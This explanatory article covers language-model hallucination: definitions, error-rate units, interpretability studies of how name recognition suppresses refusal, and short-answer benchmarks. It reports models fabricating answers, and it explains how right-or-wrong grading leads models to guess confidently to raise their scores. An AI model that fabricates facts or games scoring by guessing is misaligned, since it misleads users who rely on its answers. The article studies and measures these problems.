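# How hallucination benchmarks differ from hallucinations in real deployment

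## What counts as a hallucination, and how is one measured?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A hallucination is output that the model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the material it was given. A hallucination that invents something specific, such as a source, a quotation, a file or a completed action, is a fabrication. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation research around 2019, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. As models became more capable, the term came to cover false statements about the world as well, and much current research uses it only in that sense.

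### Why fluent text can be false

A model writes a reply by assigning a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, selecting one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. It learns these probabilities in pretraining, when developers train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this writing doesn't label statements as true or false. Training therefore rewards matching the way people write, which a false sentence can do as well as a true one. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives the example of the word "tuna". A good predictor gives weight to both "sandwich" and "salad" as the next word, but in a sentence about what one person had for lunch, usually only one of them is true. The model also can't leave a blank, because training always requires a prediction of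 the next word. It produces an admission of ignorance only when those words are a likely continuation, which later rounds of training can encourage.

Models make fewer spelling errors as they grow because spelling follows consistent patterns, which are easy to learn, but birthdays follow no pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. This is an entity question, a short question that asks for a fact about one named person, place, work or thing, which the model must recall from training.

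Kalai and colleagues turn the intuition into a bound. They divide all plausible statements into a valid set V and an erroneous set E. Any language model can then double as a classifier, which accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. They test this classifier on an even mixture of valid statements and random errors, and prove that

rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

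where δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, a quantity they argue is small after pretraining. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the dates are also missing from the training text, the classifier can do little better than toss a coin, and the bound climbs towards 100%. A related result covers facts that do appear, but rarely: if 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. All this holds even if the training text contains no errors.

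The bound does not make hallucination inevitable, because a model can escape it by abstaining, or declining to answer. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), partly blames tests that reward a lucky guess over an abstention. The analysis is also meant to cover errors unrelated to birthdays, such as miscounting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". But its most precise figures are for arbitrary facts about individuals, and it offers no comparable figure for a summary that changes a name given in the source document.

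### Errors against the world and errors against a document

That altered name is a different kind of mistake from the wrong birthday. A factual error is a statement that conflicts with the world. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model crediting Thomas Edison, rather than Alexander Graham Bell, with the first practical telephone. A faithfulness error is a statement that conflicts with, or goes beyond, the document, tool output or instructions the model was working from. In the survey's example, a passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places it in the region's mountain ranges.

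Factual errors and faithfulness errors don't always occur together. Suppose a user supplies a document that gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding, and the model, asked about the document, answers 1998. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) observe in *The Map of Misbelief* that this answer is true but still a faithfulness error. A model can also repeat a document's mistake accurately, which makes the answer faithful but false. Whether either answer counts as an error therefore depends on whether it is checked against the document or against real-world facts.

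A checker has to decide what counts as true before checking an output. Liu and colleagues give the example of a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call that a hallucination, while one who studies general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues propose that every test specify the reference that counts as true, the part of it that the model can see, and a rule for what prevails when sources conflict. An output then contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those choices.

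Researchers still disagree about borderline cases. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) would exclude an answer that agrees with the training data but has gone out of date. Its example is a model trained on text up to September 2023 that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games have taken place. *HalluLens* separates the two problems because training a model to abstain can reduce invention, but correcting outdated facts requires new information. However, an outdated answer is still wrong for the person relying on it, and outsiders can rarely inspect the training data to tell whether an answer was outdated or invented. The definition above counts an outdated answer as a factual error.

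Researchers also disagree about whether a wrong answer counts as a hallucination if the model expresses doubt. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that only confident wrong answers should count, because a phrase like "I am not sure, but maybe" warns the reader to check. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish confident errors from hedged ones, and four said they had done so in their own work. Many published hallucination rates therefore combine both kinds of error, and readers cannot tell how much each contributes.

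### Three labels for conflict

Much of the literature sorts hallucinations by what they conflict with. The labels come from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*:

- **Input-conflicting:** the output departs from what the user supplied. A user asks for a summary of a paragraph about a friend named Hill, and the model calls him Lucas.
- **Context-conflicting:** the output contradicts something the model itself wrote earlier. A reply about the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, begins with Adam Silver, the current one, and slides into talking about Stern, a former one.
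- **Fact-conflicting:** the output contradicts established knowledge, or nothing can verify it. A model gives Queen Urraca of Castile as the mother of Afonso II of Portugal, who was in fact the son of Dulce of Barcelona.

Fact-conflicting hallucinations roughly correspond to factual errors, and input-conflicting ones to faithfulness errors. The term "context-conflicting" can be confusing because engineers commonly call the supplied documents "context" too. Here it refers only to self-contradiction, and output that contradicts a supplied document is classed as input-conflicting.

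Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, applied the labels to 400 real conversations from 2023, each with two questions and two replies. Of the 251 replies they judged to contain a hallucination, 157 conflicted with facts, 85 with the user's input and nine with the model's own words. The input-conflicting group is broader than its name suggests. In one case, a user asked for instructions on making amphetamines and the model described the drug instead. That reply ignores the request, but everything in it could be true. The models are long out of date, so the proportions are only of historical interest, but the label still covers replies like this one.

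People applying such labels also disagree. In Ren and colleagues' study, three trained annotators decided only whether a reply contained a hallucination, and their Fleiss's kappa was 0.591, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some of this disagreement is no doubt carelessness, but some comes from ambiguous language. In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, Reiter describes a basketball report that said a team's "frontcourt" did most of the scoring. Some readers judged this false and others true, depending on whether they took the word to mean two players or three. Reiter would also count true statements that mislead as hallucinations. In one report, a sentence about the Grizzlies' leading scorer is followed immediately by another player's 15 points, which wrongly suggests that he scored them for the Grizzlies rather than their opponents.

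### The unit behind a rate

Even if everyone agreed on every error, a "hallucination rate" would mean nothing without a stated unit, because the unit determines the denominator. On a short-answer benchmark, a fixed set of questions with one brief correct answer each, the unit is normally the question. In longer text, evaluators may count responses containing any error, or split each response into separate factual claims and report the share that are wrong, called the claim-level error rate. With summaries, they may count documents. With agents, which are models that work through a task by calling tools such as a search engine or a terminal, they may count single steps or the whole trajectory, the full record of steps and results on one task.

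If a model writes 100 answers with 20 factual claims each, and 60 of the 2,000 claims are false, the claim-level error rate is 3%. The share of answers containing an error depends on how the 60 false claims are spread across the answers.

| How the 60 false claims fall | Claims that are wrong | Answers with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| One each in 60 answers | 3% | 60% |
| Independently, at random | 3% | about 46% |
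| Ten each in 6 answers | 3% | 6% |

A vendor could correctly advertise the first row as 97% accurate, and a critic could correctly report that most answers contain a falsehood. The middle row assumes that each claim is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, so an answer with n claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.03, a one-claim answer contains an error 3% of the time and a 20-claim answer 46% of the time. This is one reason why a score on short questions does not carry over to long answers, even if the model's error rate per claim stays the same. Similarly, if an agent misreports one tool result in a 50-step task, the error rate is 2% when counted by step and 100% when counted by trajectory.

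The same pattern appears in real data. In Ren and colleagues' conversations, 31.4% of replies contained a hallucination, but 40.8% of conversations did, because each conversation had two replies and either could contain one.

Even when a benchmark measures errors per question, the rate depends on whether it counts the questions the model declined to answer. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% wrongly on SimpleQA, a short-answer benchmark, and abstained on 52%. Its error rate is therefore 26% of all questions but 54% of those it attempted (26 of every 48). The second figure is the error rate for a user who sees only the attempted answers.

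Counting claims requires deciding where one claim ends and the next begins. "Einstein, born in Ulm in 1879, won the Nobel Prize" could be one claim or three, and the choice changes the denominator of the hallucination rate. Some researchers instead mark the erroneous stretch of text, called a span. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of labelled Arabic answers, does this because one response can combine different errors, such as a wrong name and an invented source. But annotators can disagree about where a span starts and ends. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) examined outputs that several annotators had marked independently. In 22% of the pairs of markings that differed, one annotator's spans fell inside the other's, meaning both had found the same problem but disagreed about how much text to mark. Belikova and Rykov conclude that scores computed over responses, spans and claims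 are not directly comparable, even when all of them are labelled "hallucination". None of these units reflects severity either, so a wrong drug dose counts the same as a wrong middle initial.

### Where the errors in a test come from

How researchers obtain the errors they study also shapes what they find. Belikova and Rykov group errors by origin. Natural errors are ones that a model made unprompted while doing its task and that researchers identified afterwards, as in RAGTruth, a set of labelled answers that models wrote from supplied documents. Semi-natural errors are also the model's own, but researchers chose conditions likely to provoke them. PsiloQA withholds the passage needed to answer each question, and HaluEval-Wild selects real users' queries that models are likely to answer wrongly. Synthetic errors are introduced deliberately. FAVA-Bench inserts factual mistakes into text, and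 the original HaluEval instructed ChatGPT to write plausible wrong answers.

Researchers can easily produce as many synthetic errors of each type as they want. But these errors may contain patterns left by the method used to create them, so a detector that catches them can still miss the errors a model makes on its own. Semi-natural sets are good for stress tests, but their error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because researchers chose the conditions to make the model fail. Natural errors come closest to those in deployment, though they are messy and hard to control.

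However, "natural" describes only how an error arose, not whether users would ask the question. A model that gets a researcher's trivia question wrong has made a natural error, even though real users may rarely ask such questions. Researchers also filter real conversations. Ren and colleagues started with a million, kept only English ones with exactly two exchanges, and dropped clusters of requests for stories and computer code because such output is hard to judge objectively. Their 400 conversations are authentic but provide almost no evidence about how models err when they write software.

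Short questions about named entities have shaped research on the causes of hallucination as well as benchmark scores. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic used questions about named people to trace a hallucination inside a Claude model. They found a circuit in which recognising a name switches off a default refusal to answer. People also use these models to summarise files, write code, carry out tasks through software tools and draft court filings, where an error may have nothing to do with recalling a fact about a name. How much of the harmful fabrication in these tasks resembles errors on short entity questions, and does the same mechanism operate outside those questions?

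## Which errors do the circuit studies explain?

The idea that recognising a name switches off a refusal rests mainly on two studies, one from November 2024 on small models that anyone can download and one from March 2025 on one of Anthropic's commercial models. Both looked at the model's internal signals while it handled questions about named people or things, and in both, altering a few of those signals could change the model's answer.

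### How researchers read a network's activity

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. The network's layers update these lists in turn, and the last token's final list determines the next token. Researchers have generally struggled to interpret individual neurons, because many seem to respond to several unrelated things. They look instead for features, patterns of activity that they can link to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or an unfamiliar name. A circuit is a set of features and the causal links between them that produce a behaviour.

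A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that finds features. It converts a token's list of numbers, x, into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds x from the few entries that are not. Its training minimises

‖x − rebuilt x‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries)

where the first term penalises a poor copy and the second, weighted by λ, penalises the use of many features at once. Each feature has a direction d, the pattern it adds to the copy. Researchers can therefore turn a feature up while the model is running by replacing x with x + αd, where a larger α means a stronger push. They call this steering.

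An attribution graph maps how features affect one another on a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues build these graphs by training a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate part of the network with features in place of neurons. Each arrow shows how much one active feature adds to or subtracts from another. Researchers follow the arrows back from one output token to the prompt, group similar features by hand, and test the resulting explanation by changing those features in the original model.

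### Telling known entities from unknown ones

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database, along with facts about each, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They asked Google's open Gemma 2 2B and 9B models for these facts, and repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

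They then recorded which features were active on the last token of each name. A feature's score was the share of known entities that activated it minus the share of unknown ones, or the reverse for features that detect unknown entities. They chose the feature whose lowest score across the four entity types was highest, to avoid picking one that worked only for films, for example. In Gemma 2 2B, the selected "known" feature responds to Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", while the selected "unknown" feature responds to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

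One check used the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of them in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in the 9B version and 76% in Llama, while the known-entity feature was active on 6%, 22% and 13.4%, respectively. The features therefore carry information about familiarity, but they miss many unfamiliar titles. Their activity had almost no correlation with how predictable each token was, so they don't simply detect rare words.

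Ferrando and colleagues used steering to test whether the features influence the reply. They put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which already declined to answer some of them. Turning up the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100% for every entity type, and it could make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Refusals fell sharply when they altered the model's weights so that no part of the network could write to that feature's direction. Turning up the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

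This evidence is much stronger for refusals than for hallucinations. In Llama, turning up the known-entity feature did not reduce refusals, and steering had weaker effects in both larger models than in Gemma 2 2B. The steering adjustments were also large, about twice the size of the model's internal state at that point, and their effects were erratic. The unsteered model answered Berlin when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. With the steering strength α at 400, it replied that it could find no information about him, but at 500 it called him a professional soccer player, although every player in the data set played basketball.

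The autoencoders came from the base version of Gemma, which had not yet been trained to decline questions. Because the same features changed refusals in the chat version, Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training repurposed a recognition signal the base model already had.

They also found one way the signal could affect recall. Attention heads are components that move information from one token's position to another. When Gemma answers a question about a player, early heads gather the parts of the name onto its last token, and later heads carry facts from there to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. For Kawhi Leonard, two of these later heads promote words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA". These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Turning up the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to a known name, and turning up the known-entity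 feature increased it.

The attention result was stronger in some models than in others. Ferrando and colleagues compared the effect of each model's top features with that of ten random features. The known-entity feature raised attention significantly more than all ten random features in both Gemma models, and significantly more than seven of the ten in Llama. The unknown-entity feature lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama. In Gemma 2 9B, it lowered attention significantly more than only one of them, though the second-ranked feature did better.

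### Refusal as the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They began with a fictitious person, Michael Batkin. Outside a conversation, the model completed the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays and requested a one-word answer, the model apologised and said it could find no record of him.

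The graph for the first word of that apology contains two competing routes. Features related to sport favour naming a sport, while a group of features labelled "can't answer" opposes them. This group is active when the assistant questions a premise or lacks the information to reply. It is also active by default, because features that respond to user-assistant conversations in general feed directly into it. Another group, labelled "unknown name", strengthens it. The tokens of Batkin's name and a general feature for first names activate the "unknown name" group, which suggests that the model treats any name as unfamiliar until something counteracts this.

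When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers basketball. Features specific to Jordan activate more general "known answer" and "known entity" features, and both suppress the "can't answer" group. Separate routes, one from the Jordan features and one from the word "sport", promote the word "basketball". The model can therefore suppress the refusal and still fail to find the right answer.

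Lindsey and colleagues tested this explanation by changing one group at a time. With no intervention, the model had a 99.7% probability of starting its reply about Batkin with a refusal and a 99.9% probability of starting its reply about Jordan with "Basketball". The table gives the results from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, with the strength of each change as a multiple of a baseline activity level. A minus sign means the researchers pushed the group's activity below zero.

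| Group changed | Question about Batkin | Question about Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| "Can't answer" | −10×: chess 39%, tennis 11.5% | +20×: refusal 54%, basketball 34% |
| "Known answer" | +5×: chess 51%, refusal 9% | −20×: words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| "Unknown name" | −20×: chess 88% | +20×: basketball 99% |

All but the last of the six results fit the proposed circuit. If the "unknown name" group supports refusal, turning it up should make the model decline to answer about Jordan. Instead, the answer stayed the same, and stronger pushes broke the model before they produced a refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature did produce refusals about famous players. The two studies may have found signals with somewhat different roles, despite their nearly identical labels.

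### A familiar name and the wrong paper

The Batkin experiments show that researchers can cause a hallucination by interfering with the circuit. Lindsey and colleagues also studied questions about academic papers, to explain a hallucination that the model produced without interference.

The researchers first asked the model for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. The model replied that it couldn't confidently name one. The same "can't answer" and "unknown name" groups were active, and none of the "known answer" features were. When the researchers raised those inactive features to five times the baseline, the model described Batson as a researcher with several papers but still declined to give a title. At fifteen times the baseline, activity in the two groups that support refusal fell to zero. The model then called Batson an American author and credited him with "The Batson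 Principle", supposedly a work on business ethics.

Andrej Karpathy is a much better-known AI researcher. When asked for one of his papers, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressed the groups that support refusal. When the researchers strongly inhibited these features, the refusal groups became more active and the model eventually declined to answer. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model recognised Karpathy's name and wrongly treated the question as one it could answer.

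This is good evidence that recognition helped produce the error, but it doesn't establish that the model lacked the fact. A longer reply printed with the intervention results withdraws the first title and offers "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did co-write. The network therefore had a correct answer available but failed to retrieve it on the first attempt. Even the induced refusal contained a statement that Karpathy had written many influential papers and a question about which area the user meant, rather than an admission of ignorance. Anthropic's plain-language summary attributes such misfires to cases where Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, which doesn't fit Karpathy well.

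Recognising a name is only a rough guide to whether a model can answer a particular question about it. Under Ferrando and colleagues' definition, a film with six recorded facts could count as known even if the model got two right and four wrong. The researchers also looked for features that separate right answers from wrong ones among the questions a model attempted. The best feature in Gemma 2B, an older chat model, also responds to text about undisclosed or undetermined information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, this feature would rank them correctly about 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. So the network carries some information about whether a specific answer is likely to be wrong, but that information is far from reliable.

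Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the features they found reflect any deeper knowledge of what the model knows. The model may only be guessing, from how familiar a name is, that it will have an answer. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. Steering with the known-entity feature made it lean slightly further towards "yes".

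### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues describe their circuit as a partial explanation. Their interventions required strengths far above the features' normal activity, and one of them failed. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. They therefore present the cases as proof that a mechanism exists and do not estimate how often it operates. The Karpathy reply is the only hallucination in these experiments that the assistant produced in normal operation. The chess answers and "The Batson Principle" appeared only after researchers had altered the network, and the pickleball answer came from a prompt that removed the assistant's role.

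The graphs also treat the model's attention as fixed, so they can show what information moved from one token to another, but not why. This is a serious gap here because Ferrando and colleagues found that recognition changes how strongly the fact-fetching heads attend to a name. An attribution graph of the Karpathy question would not show such an effect, even if it caused the retrieval failure.

Another problem is that the graphs normally include only active features, whereas this explanation depends on "can't answer" features that something else has suppressed. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing matched prompts about a known and an unknown person. This works well when swapping one name turns an answer into a refusal. It would be harder to apply to a faulty summary or a false report of a completed task, because neither has an obvious matching prompt for comparison.

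The transcoder can also misrepresent the order of steps inside a network. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a toy model whose workings the researchers knew. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step routes that gave the same output, and the penalty for using many features favored this replacement. The researchers also report preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. The effects on Haiku's replies are still valid, because Lindsey and colleagues changed the original model and observed what it wrote, but the exact path from the name to the refusal is less certain.

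### Four conditions that define the setting

The questions in the two studies share four properties, which mark out where the evidence applies most directly.

1. The prompt names an entity. Ferrando and colleagues measured activity on the last token of a name, and Lindsey and colleagues compared familiar names with unfamiliar ones. The latter suspect that familiar topics can suppress refusal too, but their hallucination experiments all used people.
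2. The fact must come from the model's memory. No prompt came with a document or search result that contained the answer. The attention heads in Gemma fetch facts that the model learned in training.
3. The answer is a word or short phrase. Ferrando and colleagues checked replies against database entries, while the Haiku questions asked for a sport or a title. The method favours brevity, because each graph explains one output token and, according to Anthropic, a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort to understand.
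4. Declining is an acceptable reply. Both studies used chat models whose training had taught them to decline some questions, and both measured whether an intervention produced an answer or a refusal.

The Karpathy question meets all four conditions, even though the model recognised his name. The conditions describe the question, so they cover errors about both familiar and unfamiliar people, including DeepSeek-V3's wrong guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday.

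Many ordinary requests don't meet all of these conditions. When someone supplies a contract and asks for its notice period, the model can read the answer instead of recalling it. A request for a biography names a person but calls for dozens of claims, and the model can omit a doubtful one without refusing the whole task. A lawyer who asks for cases supporting an argument may not name any, so the model has no case name to recognise before it starts writing one.

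The circuit may still be active when an error doesn't meet one of the conditions. In Haiku, the "can't answer" features receive input from user–assistant conversations in general, so they could also affect summaries, code or reports of completed work. Neither study tested those tasks, and later researchers who looked inside models for other kinds of error had to design different experiments.

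## What do short-answer benchmarks test?

The questions in the circuit studies closely resemble those in the best-known hallucination benchmarks, which ask the model to recall one date, name or number. Developers report scores on these benchmarks when they release a model. OpenAI, for example, included SimpleQA scores in the GPT-5 system card, the safety report released with the model.

### How researchers wrote and filtered the questions

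OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how human annotators wrote its 4,326 questions. Each question needed a single answer that would not change over time, and a web page to support that answer. A second annotator then answered the question without seeing the first one's answer, and OpenAI dropped the question if the two disagreed.

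The annotators also had to make the questions hard. They read four replies to each question from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one reply was wrong. Science and technology is the largest topic, followed by politics and art. About a third of the answers are dates and about a quarter are people's names. When a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions, the disagreements suggested that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty. One faulty question asked for the year in which an exhibition showed John Lennon's Rolls-Royce, but the car had appeared there in two years.

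In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) reported more problems with SimpleQA. It contained 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, probably because annotators had found an easy way to produce questions in bulk. The researchers removed near-duplicates, questions that shared a source, questions whose sources conflicted, and questions whose source websites restrict how AI companies use their pages. They also evened out the topics and answer types. Removing faulty questions made the test easier, so they also discarded questions that all the leading models answered correctly, which left 1,000 questions.

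PersonQA is an in-house OpenAI test of publicly available facts about people. OpenAI has published scores but not the questions, so outsiders can't check who wrote them or how OpenAI selected them. In its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that o3 answered 59% of the questions correctly and hallucinated on 33%, while the older o1 answered 47% correctly and hallucinated on 16%. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall.

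Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, used an agent built on GPT-5 to write the 6,000 questions in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The agent drew them from authoritative publications on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences, engineering and mathematics. It removed or rewrote ambiguous questions, and the researchers tested the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure they were difficult enough. Using GPT-5 made the set easy to extend, but Jackson and colleagues warn that GPT-5's phrasing could favour related models.

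In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced this set with version 1.1. It removed public questions and those that had become too easy, corrected faulty questions and added new ones. The current test has 3,000 private questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

Jackson and colleagues tested the models without a search engine or other tools, as did Haas and colleagues. Models with tools get nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified. Wei and colleagues set no explicit rule about search, but SimpleQA no longer tests recall when a model looks up the answers.

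In all three published tests, language models compare each reply with a reference answer and label the reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. AA-Omniscience has a fourth label for partly correct replies, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8.

Expressions of doubt complicate grading. In SimpleQA, a reply that names the right footballer and adds "I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" counts as incorrect. SimpleQA's error rate therefore includes some of the hedged errors that Kim and colleagues would exclude. Haas and colleagues told their grader to mark a reply as not attempted if it lists several candidates without choosing one. Otherwise, a model could raise its score by listing guesses until one was right.

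### Four rates from three counts

Suppose a model answers C questions correctly, answers W incorrectly and abstains on A, for a total of N = C + W + A. The table applies the usual formulas to the SimpleQA results that OpenAI published in 2025 for two of its models.

| Rate | Formula | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C/N | 22% | 24% |
| Error rate | W/N | 26% | 75% |
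| Abstention rate | A/N | 52% | 1% |
| Guessing rate | W/(W + A) | 26/78 ≈ 33% | 75/76 ≈ 99% |

The last row is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions that the model either got wrong or declined to answer. Artificial Analysis reports a similar figure, with partly correct replies also counted in the denominator, and calls it the "hallucination rate", but "guessing rate" describes it better. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better than gpt-5-thinking-mini. But for every 100 questions, it attempted 51 more, and got two more right and 49 more wrong.

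The guessing rate also differs from the error rate among attempted questions. In Haas and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 56% of the questions it attempted and Claude Opus 4 on 54%, so their answers were about equally reliable. But Gemini attempted 99% of the questions and Claude only 36%, which puts their guessing rates at about 98% and 20%.

A lucky guess counts as a correct answer in all these formulas. For birthdays this hardly matters, because a random guess is right once in 365 attempts. It matters more when only a few answers are plausible, and a single run can't show whether the model knew the answer or guessed it.

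### Why the most knowledgeable models guess so often

Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum effort setting, leads the current results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It answered 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it answered about 12% of questions wrongly. That is roughly 57% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, though because the published figures are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

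OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second in accuracy, but it guesses 59% of the time when it doesn't have the right answer, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol is 55%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rates, both 4%. The two most accurate models both guess more than half the time when they don't have the right answer.

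Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. Its guessing rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, is 50%. If it then learns the answers to ten of the questions it abstained on, it makes no new errors, but its guessing rate rises to 67% because the denominator falls from 40 to 30.

A model can therefore have a high guessing rate and still make few errors. In the original test, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a guessing rate of 26%, but it could answer so few questions correctly that about 22% of all its answers were wrong. Fable 5.2's guessing rate is about twice as high, but about 12% of its answers are wrong. The two models were tested on different versions of the question set. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest guessing rate, at 1%.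 A model that declined to answer any questions would score 0%.

Arithmetic isn't the full explanation, because a model with Fable 5.2's knowledge could still abstain on the remaining fifth of the questions. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models tended to have more knowledge but did not consistently guess less. Partial knowledge may also make abstaining harder. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply abstain when given a question in Māori, while a model with a little knowledge has to estimate whether it has enough to answer.

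The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests another possibility. If recognising a name suppresses refusal, a model that has learned about more people and places may answer more questions it should refuse, because it will recognise many names without knowing the particular fact requested. This would fit the Karpathy error, but the benchmark scores can't confirm it, since training that encourages guessing could produce the same scores.

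### How right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues develop that last explanation. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average by answering and zero by abstaining. Guessing raises the expected score whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday, where p may be 1/365. If two models have learned the same facts, the one that guesses when unsure will rank above the one that abstains.

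Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, covering subjects such as science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real users' requests out of ten, but an admission of ignorance might still score below a passable reply that contains a hallucination. Developers who train and select models to do well on such tests therefore tend to produce models that guess. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a few specialised hallucination tests can't offset hundreds of mainstream ones that reward guessing.

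Even SimpleQA's usual summary score, the F-score, can reward guessing. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are correct, which simplifies to 2C/(N + C + W), where N is the number of questions, C the number of correct answers and W the number of wrong ones. One more guess raises this score on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. For a model with an F-score of 50%, that means any guess with more than a 25% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues acknowledged this problem and suggested subtracting points for wrong answers instead.

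Kalai and colleagues propose that the instructions for each question state a confidence target, t. A right answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A model that wants the best score should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds the stated target. The next table shows what the two OpenAI models would have scored per 100 questions with the answers they gave on SimpleQA. (The paper gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

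| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −4 | −51 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −56 | −201 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −212 | −651 |

With any of these penalties, gpt-5-thinking-mini moves ahead. But neither model was told about a penalty before answering, so we can't tell from the table how well they would have adapted. This is why Kalai and colleagues want the target in the instructions. A developer who doesn't know the penalty has to guess how cautious the model should be, and different models do best under different penalties. When the instructions include the target, one model can do well at every target by adjusting when it answers, and evaluators can test this by varying t. Kalai and colleagues also want these targets added to the main benchmarks, including SWE-bench, a test in which models repair software.

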